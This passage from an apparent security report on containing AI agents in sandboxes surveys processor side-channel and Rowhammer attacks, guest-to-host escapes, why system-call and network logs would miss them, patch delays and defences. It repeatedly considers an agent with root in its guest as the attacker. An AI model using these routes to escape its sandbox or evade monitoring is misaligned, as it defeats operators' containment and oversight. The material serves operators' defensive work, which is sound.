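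The victim's program reads the data with its own permissions, so the processor does not block it. Spectre bypasses only software checks. The attacker also has to find a suitable sequence of instructions in the victim's program.

Attackers can also mistrain the part of the predictor that guesses where a jump leads. They may be able to do this from their own program, because the predictor identifies a jump by only part of its address. In Kocher and colleagues' experiments, 20 bits of the address were enough. When the victim's program reaches the jump, the processor can then briefly run an instruction sequence that the attacker picked from the victim's own memory.

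Kocher and colleagues used Spectre to read all the memory of a victim program, though they had written that program themselves for the test. They also read a web browser's memory from JavaScript running inside it, which is closer to what a sandbox faces. The attack worked on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. Prediction flaws are still turning up, and the Linux kernel documentation has a page dated May 2025 on one called Indirect Target Selection.

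### Meltdown and L1TF

Meltdown exploits a permission check that takes effect too late. When a program tried to read the kernel's memory, vulnerable processors passed the value to later instructions before stopping the program. Linux and macOS at the time mapped all of the machine's memory into the kernel's part of every program's address space and marked it off-limits to ordinary programs. Lipp and colleagues could therefore read the whole machine's memory, at up to 503 kilobytes a second. Unlike Spectre, Meltdown didn't need any particular code in the victim.

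According to the paper's summary, attackers could read the memory of other virtual machines. The body of the paper describes a narrower risk and mentions containers and an older type of Xen virtual machine that works without the processor's virtualisation features. The discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, lists the same systems and includes Docker among the containers. In a virtual machine with a second-stage page table, the guest's kernel maps only the guest's memory, so Meltdown by itself does not reach the host's memory.

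L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) can reach the host. Each page table entry marks whether its page is present in memory. If it isn't, the processor denies the access but may still run later instructions speculatively, according to Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault*. Microsoft's *Analysis and mitigation of L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF)* (2018) adds that the processor then treats the address in the entry as a physical address on the host, even if the entry belongs to a guest.

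For example, a hostile guest kernel could write a page-table entry that points to page 900 and mark the entry as not present. Normally, the second-stage table would translate guest page 900 into some other page or block the access. A vulnerable processor skips that table and looks for the host's real page 900 in the first-level cache. If the data is there, transient instructions can use it.

The attacker can choose any address in the host's memory, but can read the data only while it is in the first-level cache. The two threads of an SMT core share this cache, so a guest on one thread can attack data that the host or another guest is using on the other. The Linux kernel documentation's *L1TF* lists only certain Intel processors as affected, and newer Intel models are not vulnerable to L1TF or Meltdown. An agent with root in its guest can usually control the guest's page tables, so it is well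 placed to try L1TF on an old, unprotected server.

### Data sampling

A processor holds data in a small buffer before writing it to memory. If the program soon reads the same address, the processor can take the value straight from the buffer. In microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), a read that is going to fail receives leftover data from such a buffer, even though the data belongs to a different address. The processor discards the result, but transient instructions can first leave a trace of it in the cache.

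*Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a program with no special privileges can use the processor's buffer for writes to recover data that the kernel recently wrote. Other variants of the attack use buffers that hold data arriving from memory.

An attacker can't choose which address to read and gets only what passes through the buffer, so a secret that the victim uses often is at greater risk than one that stays untouched in memory. *MDS*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that attackers can still extract useful data by processing many samples. It lists only Intel processors as affected. With SMT, most variants can take data from the other thread running on the same core, but the variant that uses the write buffer cannot.

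### Rowhammer

Rowhammer alters memory instead of reading it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge drains away, so the chip has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs its neighbours. If a program makes the chip read the same row many times between refreshes, some nearby cells can lose enough charge for their bits to flip.

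The program reads only memory it is allowed to read, but the neighbouring row may belong to the kernel or another guest. Most bit flips would cause an error or a crash. A flip in a page table is more dangerous, because the altered entry may point to memory the program should not be able to use. This might let the attacker take control of the kernel.

Defences against Rowhammer can open a covert channel. Some chips count how often each row is opened and pause to refresh the neighbouring rows when the count gets high. Another program can notice the pause. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) measured one such channel, whose capacity stayed above 20,900 bits a second under heavy noise. Sending faster didn't always increase the capacity. With three possible signals, the channel sent 61,700 bits a second and had a capacity of 46,700. With four,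 it sent 76,800, but errors rose to 29% and the capacity fell to 10,100.

### Why page tables and VM exits do not stop these attacks

In a cache attack, the attacker and the victim each use only memory that their page tables allow, and the attacker gets information from how long its own reads take. In a Spectre attack, the victim is also allowed to read the secret. In data sampling, the leaked value comes from a buffer rather than the address the attacker requested, so that address's page-table entry does not protect it. Meltdown and L1TF break a page-table rule, but the processor enforces the rule only after the transient instructions have used the data.

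VM exits don't help because these attacks mostly read memory, take branches and check the time, which normally requires no exit. If a read fails because of the guest's own page tables, the processor reports the fault to the guest's kernel, which the attacker may control. gVisor's Sentry doesn't intercept these ordinary instructions either.

Weissman and colleagues argue that separate address spaces still help because the VMM's memory isn't mapped in the guest, so guest code cannot read it directly, even transiently. This leaves Spectre and data sampling as the main risks. The argument fails on processors vulnerable to L1TF, where the attacker can use an address that the second-stage table doesn't map. Amazon's security team agreed with them that Firecracker doesn't protect against these attacks on its own and depends on processor updates and secure host and guest operating systems.

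### What the logs would miss

An operator who records every system call and network packet would see little of such an attack, because it consists mostly of memory reads, branches and time measurements, none of which requires a system call. The discoverers of Meltdown and Spectre say that the attacks leave no traces in traditional log files and are hard to tell apart from ordinary programs.

Processors can count events such as cache misses, and researchers have proposed using these counts to detect cache attacks. Flush+Flush causes no cache misses in the attacker's program, so detectors that rely on those misses fail to detect it. Meltdown causes faults, which a kernel could count, but a feature of some Intel processors let Lipp and colleagues suppress them.

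The discoverers of Meltdown and Spectre did not know whether anyone had used either in a real attack. MIT's *Meltdown FAQ*, written for a university course, says its author knew of no attack that used Meltdown. Such attacks may well be rare, because attackers often have easier methods. But if these attacks leave so little evidence, the absence of known cases is a weak reason to believe that nobody has used them.

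Stolen data still has to leave the machine. A network log might record an agent sending an unusual amount of data to an outside address, although it wouldn't show that the data came from another guest. If two sandboxes on the same host exchange data through a cache or a memory chip, the exchange won't appear in the network log.

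## Which processor attacks have crossed the boundary of a virtual machine?

In 2025, researchers stole a web server's private key from one virtual machine on Google's cloud using only another virtual machine on the same host. They owned both guests and had Google's permission. Some published attacks let an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel it runs on. Others let a guest read the memory of its host or of another guest. A third kind lets a hostile host attack a guest that the processor is supposed to protect from it.

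### The 2023 tests of Firecracker

Weissman and colleagues tested how much protection Firecracker itself adds against processor attacks under two threat models. In the user-to-user model, one customer's code tries to read another customer's data from a neighbouring microVM, while both run on shared hardware or when they take turns on one core. In the user-to-host model, the code tries to read data from Firecracker, KVM or the rest of the host's kernel. The attacker doesn't control the guest's kernel in either model, so an agent with root in its guest has more control than the attacker they studied.

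Their server had an Intel Skylake processor and ran Linux 5.10. They ran existing demonstration programs for Spectre and data sampling directly on the host, inside a microVM and, where possible, across two microVMs. They used the settings AWS recommended for Firecracker hosts, which include turning SMT off, and repeated the tests with SMT on.

| Attack | Result between two microVMs |
|---|---|
| Spectre, wrong guess about a check | Leaked with SMT on or off |
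| Spectre, wrong guess about a jump's destination | Leaked only with SMT on |
| Spectre, wrong guess about a return address | No leak |
| Medusa, a form of data sampling | Several variants leaked even with SMT off |
| RIDL, another form of data sampling | Turning SMT off stopped most variants |

Weissman and colleagues also list the jump variant in their summary as an attack that works with SMT off, but their measurements show no leak between microVMs in that case.

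One combination of Medusa attack and victim program leaked data between two microVMs but not between two ordinary programs on the host. The researchers think the extra layer of memory translation is the likely cause. Linux has a setting that overwrites the processor's internal buffers before less trusted code runs, and enabling it on the host stopped this leak. AWS did not mention the setting in its recommendations, although most Linux distributions turn it on by default.

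The tests support the researchers' conclusion, which AWS accepted, that Firecracker adds no processor-level defence. The tests don't show that an attacker could have stolen a real customer's data. The victims were demonstration programs written to be attacked. For the Spectre tests between microVMs, the researchers turned off address randomisation, which normally hides where a program's code and data are. They kept an old version of the processor's microcode, its updatable internal software, because a newer one would have disabled a feature that some of the attacks need. AWS told them that its own services had additional protections and that it planned to update its recommendations.

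Some of these results are now outdated. Google found a Linux bug that disabled a protection meant to stop one thread on a core from training the other's branch predictor. Weissman and colleagues found the same faulty code in their kernel and suspect it caused the leak through mistrained jumps. Some newer Intel processors are immune to most data sampling attacks. But later researchers have attacked up-to-date systems with default protections on, and one of their attacks worked on a production cloud.

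### From a program to the kernel

Kernels defend against mistrained jumps by clearing or isolating the branch predictor before they rely on it. In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented a way around this defense. According to The Hacker News' *New Interrupt Injection Attack Can Bypass Spectre v2 Defenses* (2026), they used hardware interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its current work and run a handler in the kernel. If an interrupt arrives after the kernel has cleared the predictor but before the next jump, the handler's own jumps can train the predictor again.

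On AMD's Zen 2 processors, this gap is only two instructions long, but Linux lets any user schedule an interrupt to the nanosecond, and between 5% and 12% of the researchers' interrupts landed in the gap. On a Zen 2 machine running Linux 6.14 with all default protections enabled, their exploit read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with about 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it found and read the file that stores the system's password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords).

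AMD lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected but reports demonstrations only on Zen 1 and Zen 2. On two Intel processors, Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions in the kernel but didn't leak any data. They believe an attacker could carry out a full attack on Intel processors by combining their method with instruction sequences that earlier researchers found in kernels. Intel says its existing guidance covers the problem and plans no further measures. The Hacker News checked that guidance and found no mention of interrupts.

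The Linux fix, dated 2 June, makes the kernel behave as if an interrupted clearing sequence had finished. As of early August, the flaw had no CVE number, and AMD's bulletin did not list the kernel versions that contained the fix. To check for the fix, administrators had to search their kernel's history for a change titled "Make Safe-RET robust against interrupt injection".

The second recent attack on the kernel uses a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the system is running. Web browsers have such compilers for JavaScript, and Linux has one for small packet filters. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the VUSec research group at VU Amsterdam and its partners, explains that a processor can keep a prediction about compiled code after the compiler has deleted it. If the compiler then puts new code in the same memory, the processor may briefly jump to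 the old destination, which can now be in the middle of a new instruction. Bytes read from the wrong starting point can form different instructions, which an attacker can control by choosing what the compiler translates.

VUSec built two complete exploits against the Linux kernel. Reports of their speed differ by a factor of about 700. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives 5.7 kilobytes a second on Intel's Raptor Cove core and 5.4 on the Lion Cove core. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* and IlSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux* both give 8 bytes a second. The figures may describe different exploits or different stages of one attack. IlSoftware.it also reports that recovering the root password's hash took an average of three minutes on Raptor Cove and five on Lion Cove. Those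 times indicate the danger better than either rate. The attacker would still have to work out the password from its hash, which is hard if the password is strong.

Every Intel, AMD and Arm processor that VUSec tested kept outdated predictions, but the complete exploits run only on Intel. Linux developers added a fix in July 2026, before the attack became public, and copied it to older supported kernels, according to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*. The kernel now clears the predictor when it reuses memory for compiled filters.

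From a container, both attacks read the host kernel's memory, including other containers' data. Docker's default block on the `bpf` system call probably doesn't prevent Branch Target Reuse, because the exploits use an older type of filter that programs can install through other calls. In a microVM, the attacks would expose only the guest's kernel, which an agent with root already controls. To reach beyond the guest, the attacker needs a way to influence code on the host.

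### From a guest to its host

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, lets a guest steer some of the processor's predictions for the host. Existing hardware protections stop a guest from steering predictions in the host's kernel. But on some processors a guest can still steer them in user-mode programs on the host, such as QEMU, Semiconductor Engineering reports from the paper's summary.

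When KVM passes a device request to QEMU, the predictor may still hold training from the guest, which can make QEMU leak a secret through the cache. The attack worked on unmodified QEMU with the host's default settings. It affects AMD's Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors and Intel's older Coffee Lake. The researchers write in a summary carried by Openwall (2025) that recent Intel processors separate guest and host better but still have gaps.

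On a Zen 4 processor, VMScape read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers found and extracted a disk encryption key in 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). QEMU encrypted the guest's disk on the host, so the key was in QEMU's memory, which the guest should not have been able to read.

VMScape reads only the VMM process that serves the attacker's own guest, so it does not by itself expose other guests. It matters to operators who keep secrets on the host to hide them from the agent, because the guest could read secrets in the VMM's memory, such as a disk key or a storage password. The researchers attacked QEMU, not Firecracker. Firecracker is also an ordinary program on the host, so a guest might train its branch predictions in the same way, but the attacker would have to find suitable instructions in a much smaller program.

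Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing protections can stop the attack and that Intel engineers helped Linux developers apply them to programs such as QEMU. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* explains that, with the fix, Linux clears the branch predictor after a VM exit, before returning to the VMM.

The fixes for VMScape and Branch Target Reuse both use IBPB, a processor command meant to erase predictions about where jumps lead. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) describes an exploit that read another program's data because faulty microcode on two Intel core designs left some predictions in place after an IBPB. One of the two was Raptor Cove, on which VUSec later ran its Branch Target Reuse exploit. An operator who updates the kernel on a machine with either design therefore needs current microcode too.

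### From one guest to another

The theft on Google's cloud combined two flaws that were already seven years old. L1TF, described earlier, lets a guest read any host data in a core's first-level cache. On processors without a hardware fix, cloud companies rely on software measures. The host empties this cache before it resumes a guest, and it lets two guests use the same core at once only if they trust each other, for example because they belong to the same customer.

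These measures isolate guests from each other but not from the hypervisor, which runs on a guest's core whenever that guest causes a VM exit. With SMT on, the guest can read the cache while the hypervisor is using it. Linux developers knew about this weakness but doubted that anyone could exploit it in so short a time.

An attacker who wants a particular secret has to get the hypervisor to load it into the cache. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues found code in KVM that could be made to do this. KVM lets a guest specify one of its virtual processors by number, and checks that number against the length of a list before reading the entry. As in the earlier Spectre example, the processor may read far outside the list before the check finishes. Developers considered such patterns mostly harmless because the code did nothing to reveal the value it read. With L1TF, however, the guest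 can read the value from the cache once it has been loaded. The researchers called their attack L1TF Reloaded. The Linux fix keeps the number within the list's bounds even while the processor is speculating.

The researchers rented whole machines from Google and Amazon, so that no other customer's data was at risk, and started the attacking and victim guests themselves. They had root in the attacking guest but no inside information about the host. Both companies confirmed that machines shared between customers use the same hardware and software.

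On Google's N1 machines, the attack recovered the complete private key of an Nginx web server in the victim's guest in 25 of 28 runs. Successful runs took 14.2 hours on average. Anyone with this key could impersonate the website. The researchers then added guests that put heavy loads on the caches, disks and network, and sent the web server 100 requests a second. All ten of these runs succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average, so the attack also works on a busy machine.

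On Amazon's C5 machines, the attack read some host data but could not obtain the victim's key. Amazon removes guests' memory from its hypervisor's page tables, so the hypervisor can't load that memory by mistake, even speculatively. Hertogh and colleagues did not check whether guest data might still leak from other places, such as buffers for network and disk traffic.

Google awarded the researchers more than $150,000, the highest payment its cloud bounty programme had made. It then gave its vulnerable machines a protection that normally keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's page tables. Both companies also installed the Linux fix. Google had already searched KVM for risky patterns of this kind in 2020 and removed those it found, but missed this one.

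Vulnerable processors are still common enough to matter. Hertogh and colleagues found that four of the ten Intel-based types of general-purpose machine that Amazon rents out, and four of Google's twenty, might run on processors with L1TF. They could not find out how many actual machines that represents.

In one respect, the attack is easier to mount against agent sandboxes than against cloud customers. A cloud customer can't easily choose who shares their machine, so an attacker may have to rent many virtual machines to land on the same host as a particular victim. When an operator runs hundreds of agents on one host, each agent already shares it with the others.

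| Attack | Published | Processors | Attacker and target | Leak rate | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMScape | September 2025 | AMD Zen 1 to 5, Intel Coffee Lake | Guest to VMM on the host | 32 bytes/s | Clear the predictor before returning to the VMM |
| L1TF Reloaded | August 2025 | Intel server processors up to Skylake | Guest to host; to another guest on Google's cloud | About 1 byte/s | Keep the number in range during speculation |
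| Interrupt injection | August 2026 | AMD Zen 1 to 4; no complete attack on Intel | Program to kernel | 5.47 bytes/s | Treat an interrupted clearing sequence as finished |
| Branch Target Reuse | September 2026 | Complete attack on Intel; weakness also in AMD and Arm | Program to kernel | 8 bytes/s or 5.7 KB/s, depending on the report | Clear the predictor when reusing filter memory |

### How long does it take to steal a secret?

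Many encryption keys are only 32 bytes long. VMScape reads 32 bytes a second, so copying such a key takes one second. Copying a gigabyte (a billion bytes) takes 31 million seconds, about a year. The next table repeats the calculation for the other rates and assumes that every byte arrives correctly.

| Rate | 32-byte key | One gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte/s (L1TF Reloaded) | 32 seconds | 32 years |
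| 5.47 bytes/s (interrupt injection) | 6 seconds | 5.8 years |
| 8 bytes/s (Branch Target Reuse, lower figure) | 4 seconds | 4 years |
| 32 bytes/s (VMScape) | 1 second | 1 year |
| 5.7 KB/s (Branch Target Reuse, higher figure) | 0.006 seconds | 2 days |

Most of these attacks are far too slow to copy a database, but any of them could copy the key that unlocks it. The real attacks took much longer than the few seconds in the table because the attacker first had to find the secret. VMScape can copy 32 bytes in a second, but the whole attack took 18 minutes.

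Hertogh and colleagues timed each stage of L1TF Reloaded on Google's machines. In an average run, they spent 10.9 hours finding the physical address of the list in KVM, which they needed to read chosen parts of the host's memory. Finding the victim's guest took another 2.6 hours, and finding the web server inside it took 0.3 hours. Reading the key took 0.4 hours, about 3% of the total.

The researchers found the key by following the kernel's own records. They assumed the host had 825 gigabytes of memory, and reading all of it at one byte a second would take about 26,000 years. A kernel keeps a record of each running program, which contains the addresses of further records, including the program's page tables. They followed these addresses to the key and read only a tiny part of the memory. About half the bytes they read on Google's machines were incorrect, but they could repeat a reading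 when a result looked wrong. They could tell when they had the right key because it consists of two prime numbers, and a misread number is very unlikely to be prime.

A faster attack would help most when the attacker has to search memory for the secret. It would help little if the attacker already knew the exact location, since even the slowest attack needs only half a minute to read a 32-byte key. Anything that helps locate data, such as a separate flaw that reveals kernel addresses, can therefore help an attacker more than a higher leak rate.

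How long a sandbox runs also matters, because the search takes time. The first stage of L1TF Reloaded took from half an hour to three days, depending on luck. An agent is unlikely to finish it if its microVM is destroyed after two minutes, but may have enough time if it works on a project for several days. A key that changes every hour might also expire before the attacker finds it.

### When the host is the attacker

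Some recent processor attacks run in the opposite direction, from the host into the guest. Confidential virtual machines are for customers who don't want to trust the cloud company that runs the host. The processor encrypts the guest's memory and checks that the host has not tampered with it. Researchers who test this protection assume that the attacker already controls the host.

StackWarp, which researchers at the German institute CISPA published in January 2026, is one such attack on AMD's confidential guests. A hostile host changes an internal processor setting while the guest runs on the other thread of the same core. This shifts the guest's stack pointer, the address a program uses to keep track of its current work, and can make the guest skip a check or follow the wrong instructions. Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, also targets AMD's confidential guests. While the machine starts, a hostile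 host misconfigures the hardware that routes memory traffic, so the processor does not set up its protection correctly.

A guest's own kernel should not be able to mount either StackWarp or Fabricked. Trying to change a processor setting like the one StackWarp uses normally causes a VM exit, and KVM can refuse the change. Fabricked requires control over how the physical machine starts, which happens before any guest exists. An agent would first have to escape to the host by some other means, and could then use these attacks against confidential guests on the same machine, whose owners expected them to be safe even from a compromised host.

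These attacks therefore add little risk for an operator who owns the host and wants to contain an agent. They matter more to a customer who sends confidential data to an agent on somebody else's machine.

### Rowhammer on current memory

Rowhammer flips bits in memory, so it has no leak rate. DDR5, the current generation of main memory, has built-in defences against it. In *Phoenix* (2025), researchers at ETH Zurich and Google bypassed these defences on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix. Their fastest attack gave an ordinary program control of the kernel in 109 seconds. They also judged that an attacker could use the bit flips on most of the modules to corrupt login keys in a neighbouring virtual machine.

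Graphics memory has the same weakness. In *GPUHammer* (2025), researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor from a program that shared the processor with the victim. A single flipped bit could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error correction repairs such single flips, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on.

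The GPU attack damaged another user's data but did not take over the host. Giving each agent its own GPU removes the shared memory that the attack requires, but main memory is harder to divide this way.

### Have attackers used these methods outside laboratories?

No criminal or state is publicly known to have used one of these attacks to escape a virtual machine. VUSec, whose members developed L1TF Reloaded, acknowledges that after eight years of research many security specialists still doubted that transient execution attacks were a serious threat in practice. The attacks are slow and unreliable, they require unusual expertise, and the attacker's code must run on the same processor as the victim's.

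Processor attacks that cross the boundary of a virtual machine are probably rare. Someone with root in a guest could take over an unpatched host through a flaw in KVM instead of spending 14 hours on one key. Even L1TF Reloaded needed manual work for each cloud, because the researchers had to figure out how Google's and Amazon's kernels laid out their data structures.

Hertogh and colleagues developed and ran L1TF Reloaded on Google's and Amazon's production machines over several months. Both companies knew about the research, but neither company's monitoring detected the attack, even though Google had been watching for certain L1TF attacks since 2018. Attacks the companies didn't know about could also have gone undetected.

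Cloudflare's Workers service runs code from many customers and moves code that looks suspicious into separate processes. Researchers showed in 2026 that this separation was insufficient in production. The Hacker News reports that the researchers accessed no customer data, that Cloudflare has since strengthened its defences, and that the company found no signs of exploitation over the previous three years. The lack of signs is only mildly reassuring, since such an attack might have left no trace.

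Operators should still prioritize flaws that allow a full escape, since attackers can exploit them faster and gain more. Processor attacks deserve higher priority on a host that runs strangers' code for days beside a valuable, long-lived key. The exploit code for L1TF Reloaded is public, so attackers no longer have to devise the method themselves, and a machine with an old processor and a missing patch may still be vulnerable.

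## What do patches, configuration and separate hardware achieve?

A patch removes one known flaw. Configuration can stop attackers from reaching a whole group of flaws, including some that nobody has found yet. Separate hardware changes who is harmed when an attack succeeds. Each of these measures interrupts work, removes features or uses computing power, and some of these effects depend so much on the workload that operators have to measure them themselves.

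### Patching the host

A kernel fix goes through several stages before it protects a server. Kernel developers accept it into the main version of Linux and copy it into older supported versions. A distribution such as Ubuntu then builds and tests a package, and the operator installs it and restarts the host.

The fix for Januscape entered the main version of the Linux kernel on 19 June 2026 and reached older versions on 4 July, two days before the flaw and an exploit became public, according to Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026). Many operators still couldn't install it. Cozystack's cloud platform runs on Talos Linux, which had no release with the fix on the day of disclosure. Five days later, Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, listed the fix as pending for all seven affected Ubuntu releases. On 13 July, Sim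 and Mehta (2026) wrote that SUSE was still working on a fix for Harvester, its product for running virtual machines. By then, anyone who followed changes to the kernel had been able to read the fix for 24 days.

Installing a patched kernel package doesn't protect a host that is still running the old kernel. The hosting company ITLDC describes its response to PwnEscape in *CVE-2026-99999*. It scheduled restarts across its servers from 20 to 22 October and expected each customer's virtual machine to be down for five to seven minutes. Some vendors offer live patches, which replace kernel code without a restart, but not for every flaw. ITLDC also warns that standby machines can rejoin a cluster months later with an old kernel. Version numbers are a poor way to check whether a kernel is patched, because distributions often add fixes to older versions.

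Restarts disrupt less work on hosts that run short agent jobs. The operator can stop sending new jobs to a host, let the current ones finish and then restart it. Jobs that run for days have to move to another host or start again.

Operators sometimes have a stopgap. Clubic reports that the hosting company Hetzner installed a temporary eBPF filter against PwnEscape, while its competitor Netcup began restarting servers. For Dirty Frag, AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* advised customers to stop the affected modules from loading. If a module was already loaded and the customer didn't need it, they also had to restart.

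### How late fixes reach sandbox products

An operator who installs a ready-made sandbox also depends on its makers to adopt new versions of its engine (the VMM, application kernel or container program that isolates the code). Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared these delays in the five products they tested. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc almost always released a fix on the day they announced the flaw, so the typical delay was zero. Andronchik and Lokhmakov caution that this is weak evidence of how fast the developers work, because people who report such flaws usually keep them secret until a fix is ready.

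The products themselves differed much more.

| Product | Engine version, May 2026 | Published fixes missing |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Latest release | None |
| Daytona | Current runc, from Docker's packages | None |
| microsandbox | New libkrun every one to three months | None, since libkrun has no published flaws |
| e2b, on the operator's own servers | Same Firecracker for 399 days | One, for at least 44 days |
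| arrakis | Same Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days | Two, for at least 7 and at least 90 days |

The 471 days are the age of the Cloud Hypervisor version that arrakis uses, not the delay of any one fix. Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 releases in that time, and the two serious fixes came late. The fix missing from e2b is for CVE-2026-5747, so it matters only where Firecracker's PCI support is on. Customers of e2b's hosted service can't see which version it runs.

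The type of sandbox didn't predict how up to date its patches were. Daytona's containers isolate code less strongly than arrakis's microVMs do, but Daytona had every published runc fix when installed according to its guide. An operator who installs runc from Ubuntu 24.04's archive instead doesn't get the fixes for three container escapes from November 2025, because Ubuntu judged the changes too intrusive to add to its older version of runc.

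gVisor's developers reverse the usual order and often publish a fix long before they announce the flaw. For four flaws, the fixed release came out between 165 and 458 days before the announcement. Operators who always run the latest release benefit from this. Those who stay on an old one get no warning that it is unsafe, although an attacker who reads the code changes might work it out.

### Turning off nested virtualisation

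Turning off nested virtualisation blocks Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-99312, but not ITScape, PwnEscape or flaws in the VMM's devices. VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* says that current kernels turn nesting on by default, so an operator who has never checked the setting probably has it on.

Turning nesting off has no lasting downside for agents that don't use it, but the change is disruptive to make. Arnold's instructions begin with stopping every virtual machine on the host, because the administrator has to unload and reload KVM. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) says that some Cozystack users couldn't turn nesting off at all. Once a fixed kernel was available, Cozystack told users to undo the change and upgrade. The upgrade fixed Januscape, but anyone who turned nesting back on on an AMD host was exposed to CVE-2026-99312,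 which became public in November. An operator whose agents don't need nesting should leave it off even on a patched host.

Programs on the host can also reach KVM by opening `/dev/kvm` and creating a guest. Хакер's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026) reports that Red Hat Enterprise Linux lets every user write to this file, so an ordinary program could use Januscape to gain root. According to Arnold, unprivileged containers lack the necessary permission, but privileged ones may have it. Operators can block this route by limiting access to `/dev/kvm` to the accounts that run VMMs.

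### How much of the time is a host exposed?

Two quantities determine how long known flaws leave a host open. One is λ, the number of relevant flaws that researchers disclose each year. The other is *w*, the time from a disclosure until the host runs a fixed kernel. At any given moment, the host is exposed if somebody disclosed a relevant flaw within the preceding period *w*. If disclosures are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, the number in that period follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*w*. The chance of no disclosures is then e^(−λw), so the share of time exposed is:

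1 − e^(−λw)

If *w* is 14 days (0.038 years), the host is exposed 3.8% of the time with one flaw a year and 14% of the time with four. The table also includes a fast operator and the delays of 44 and 90 days found in e2b and arrakis.

| Time to patch | One flaw a year | Four flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 14 days | 3.8% | 14% |
| 44 days | 11% | 38% |
| 90 days | 22% | 63% |

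Four flaws a year is realistic for an AMD host with nesting on, since Januscape, Zapscape, CVE-2026-99312 and PwnEscape all affected such hosts in 2026. Turning nesting off would have left only PwnEscape and reduced the exposure from 14% to 3.8% without faster patching.

The formula assumes that an attacker can reach every counted flaw and that the operator has no stopgap. It also assumes that disclosures don't cluster, although they often do, because one discovery leads researchers to search the same code. When disclosures cluster, the periods of exposure overlap, so the host is exposed for less time in total but has several open flaws at once. If the delay varies between flaws, the formula works with the average, which a few very late fixes can raise a lot.

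Its weakest part is that it starts at the disclosure, because an attacker who reads kernel changes can start earlier. Developers accepted the PwnEscape fix on 8 October, which made it visible. ITLDC finished its planned restarts 14 days later, though only about a week after the flaw became widely known.

The formula also leaves out the time before anyone published the flaw. Januscape was in the kernel from 2010 and PwnEscape from 2008. A host that offered nesting throughout was vulnerable to Januscape for about 16 years, and the formula counts only the last two weeks, or 0.24% of that time. For PwnEscape, two weeks out of 18 years is 0.21%. Nobody knows whether an attacker found either flaw before it was published. The formula therefore measures exposure only to attackers who rely on published flaws, and even an operator who patches within an hour remains exposed to attackers who use unpublished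 ones.

### Confining the VMM

Confining the VMM limits what attackers can do after they take it over through a flaw such as CVE-2026-5747. A December 2024 version of Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* strongly advises operators to use the jailer and keep the default seccomp filter. It also advises giving every microVM its own user and group ID on the host, so an attacker who breaks out of one jail still lacks permission to read other microVMs' disk images.

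According to the guide, a guest can also fill the host's memory or disk without breaking out, by writing to its virtual serial port. Firecracker doesn't limit this output, so operators have to cap or discard it. The same applies to Firecracker's log files, because a guest can cause log entries.

The ready-made products use little of this protection. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for seven hardening measures, including seccomp, dropped capabilities and a limit on the number of processes, but couldn't assess one, SELinux, on their test server. By default, e2b applied two measures to its VMM, arrakis one and microsandbox none. All three ran the VMM with root's full capabilities. An operator can probably add most of the missing measures through systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov inferred this from the products' source code and did not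 check that the VMMs still run with the measures added. They suspect that user namespaces could cut off the VMM's access to KVM.

The overhead of confinement is mostly setup time. A seccomp filter adds a short check to every system call, but e2b's Firecracker made only about 167 calls per heavy Python run in tests, so the delay is negligible.

Confining the VMM doesn't help against Januscape or PwnEscape, because those flaws are in the host's kernel. The confining code can also have flaws. For example, Firecracker's 2026 jailer flaw, CVE-2026-1386, could let an attacker overwrite host files through a symbolic link, a file that points to another file.

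### Choosing processor defences

Linux has a separate defence for nearly every published processor attack, and most of these defences slow the machine. In the Linux kernel documentation, *Attack Vector Controls* groups the attacks by where they come from and what they target. User-to-kernel and user-to-user attacks come from a program running directly on the host, which includes code in a container. Guest-to-host and guest-to-guest attacks come from a virtual machine. Cross-thread attacks come from whatever is running on the other thread of the same core. An administrator can turn off the defences for a whole group that doesn't apply, and the kernel's developers add new attacks to the groups as researchers find them.

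An operator who runs only microVMs might turn off the user-to-kernel defences to regain some speed, since no agent runs directly on the host. That would weaken the jailer, because attackers who took over the VMM could then use a processor attack to read the host kernel's memory. An operator who cares only about keeping guests apart still needs the guest-to-host defences. The host kernel maps all of the machine's memory, so a guest that can read the kernel's memory can also read other guests' data.

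Linux turns on the defences against the first four kinds of attack by default, but only some of those against cross-thread attacks. It leaves SMT on even for processors that are safe only with it off. According to kernel documentation hosted by Toradex, Linux has a similar default for L1TF because full protection can slow a machine significantly.

| Defence | What it stops | Cost | What it leaves |
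|---|---|---|---|
| SMT off | Attacks from the other thread of a core | Up to 30% of computing power | Attacks by programs that take turns on a core |
| Core scheduling | The same attacks, between sandboxes that don't trust each other | Idle threads | Attacks on the host's kernel |
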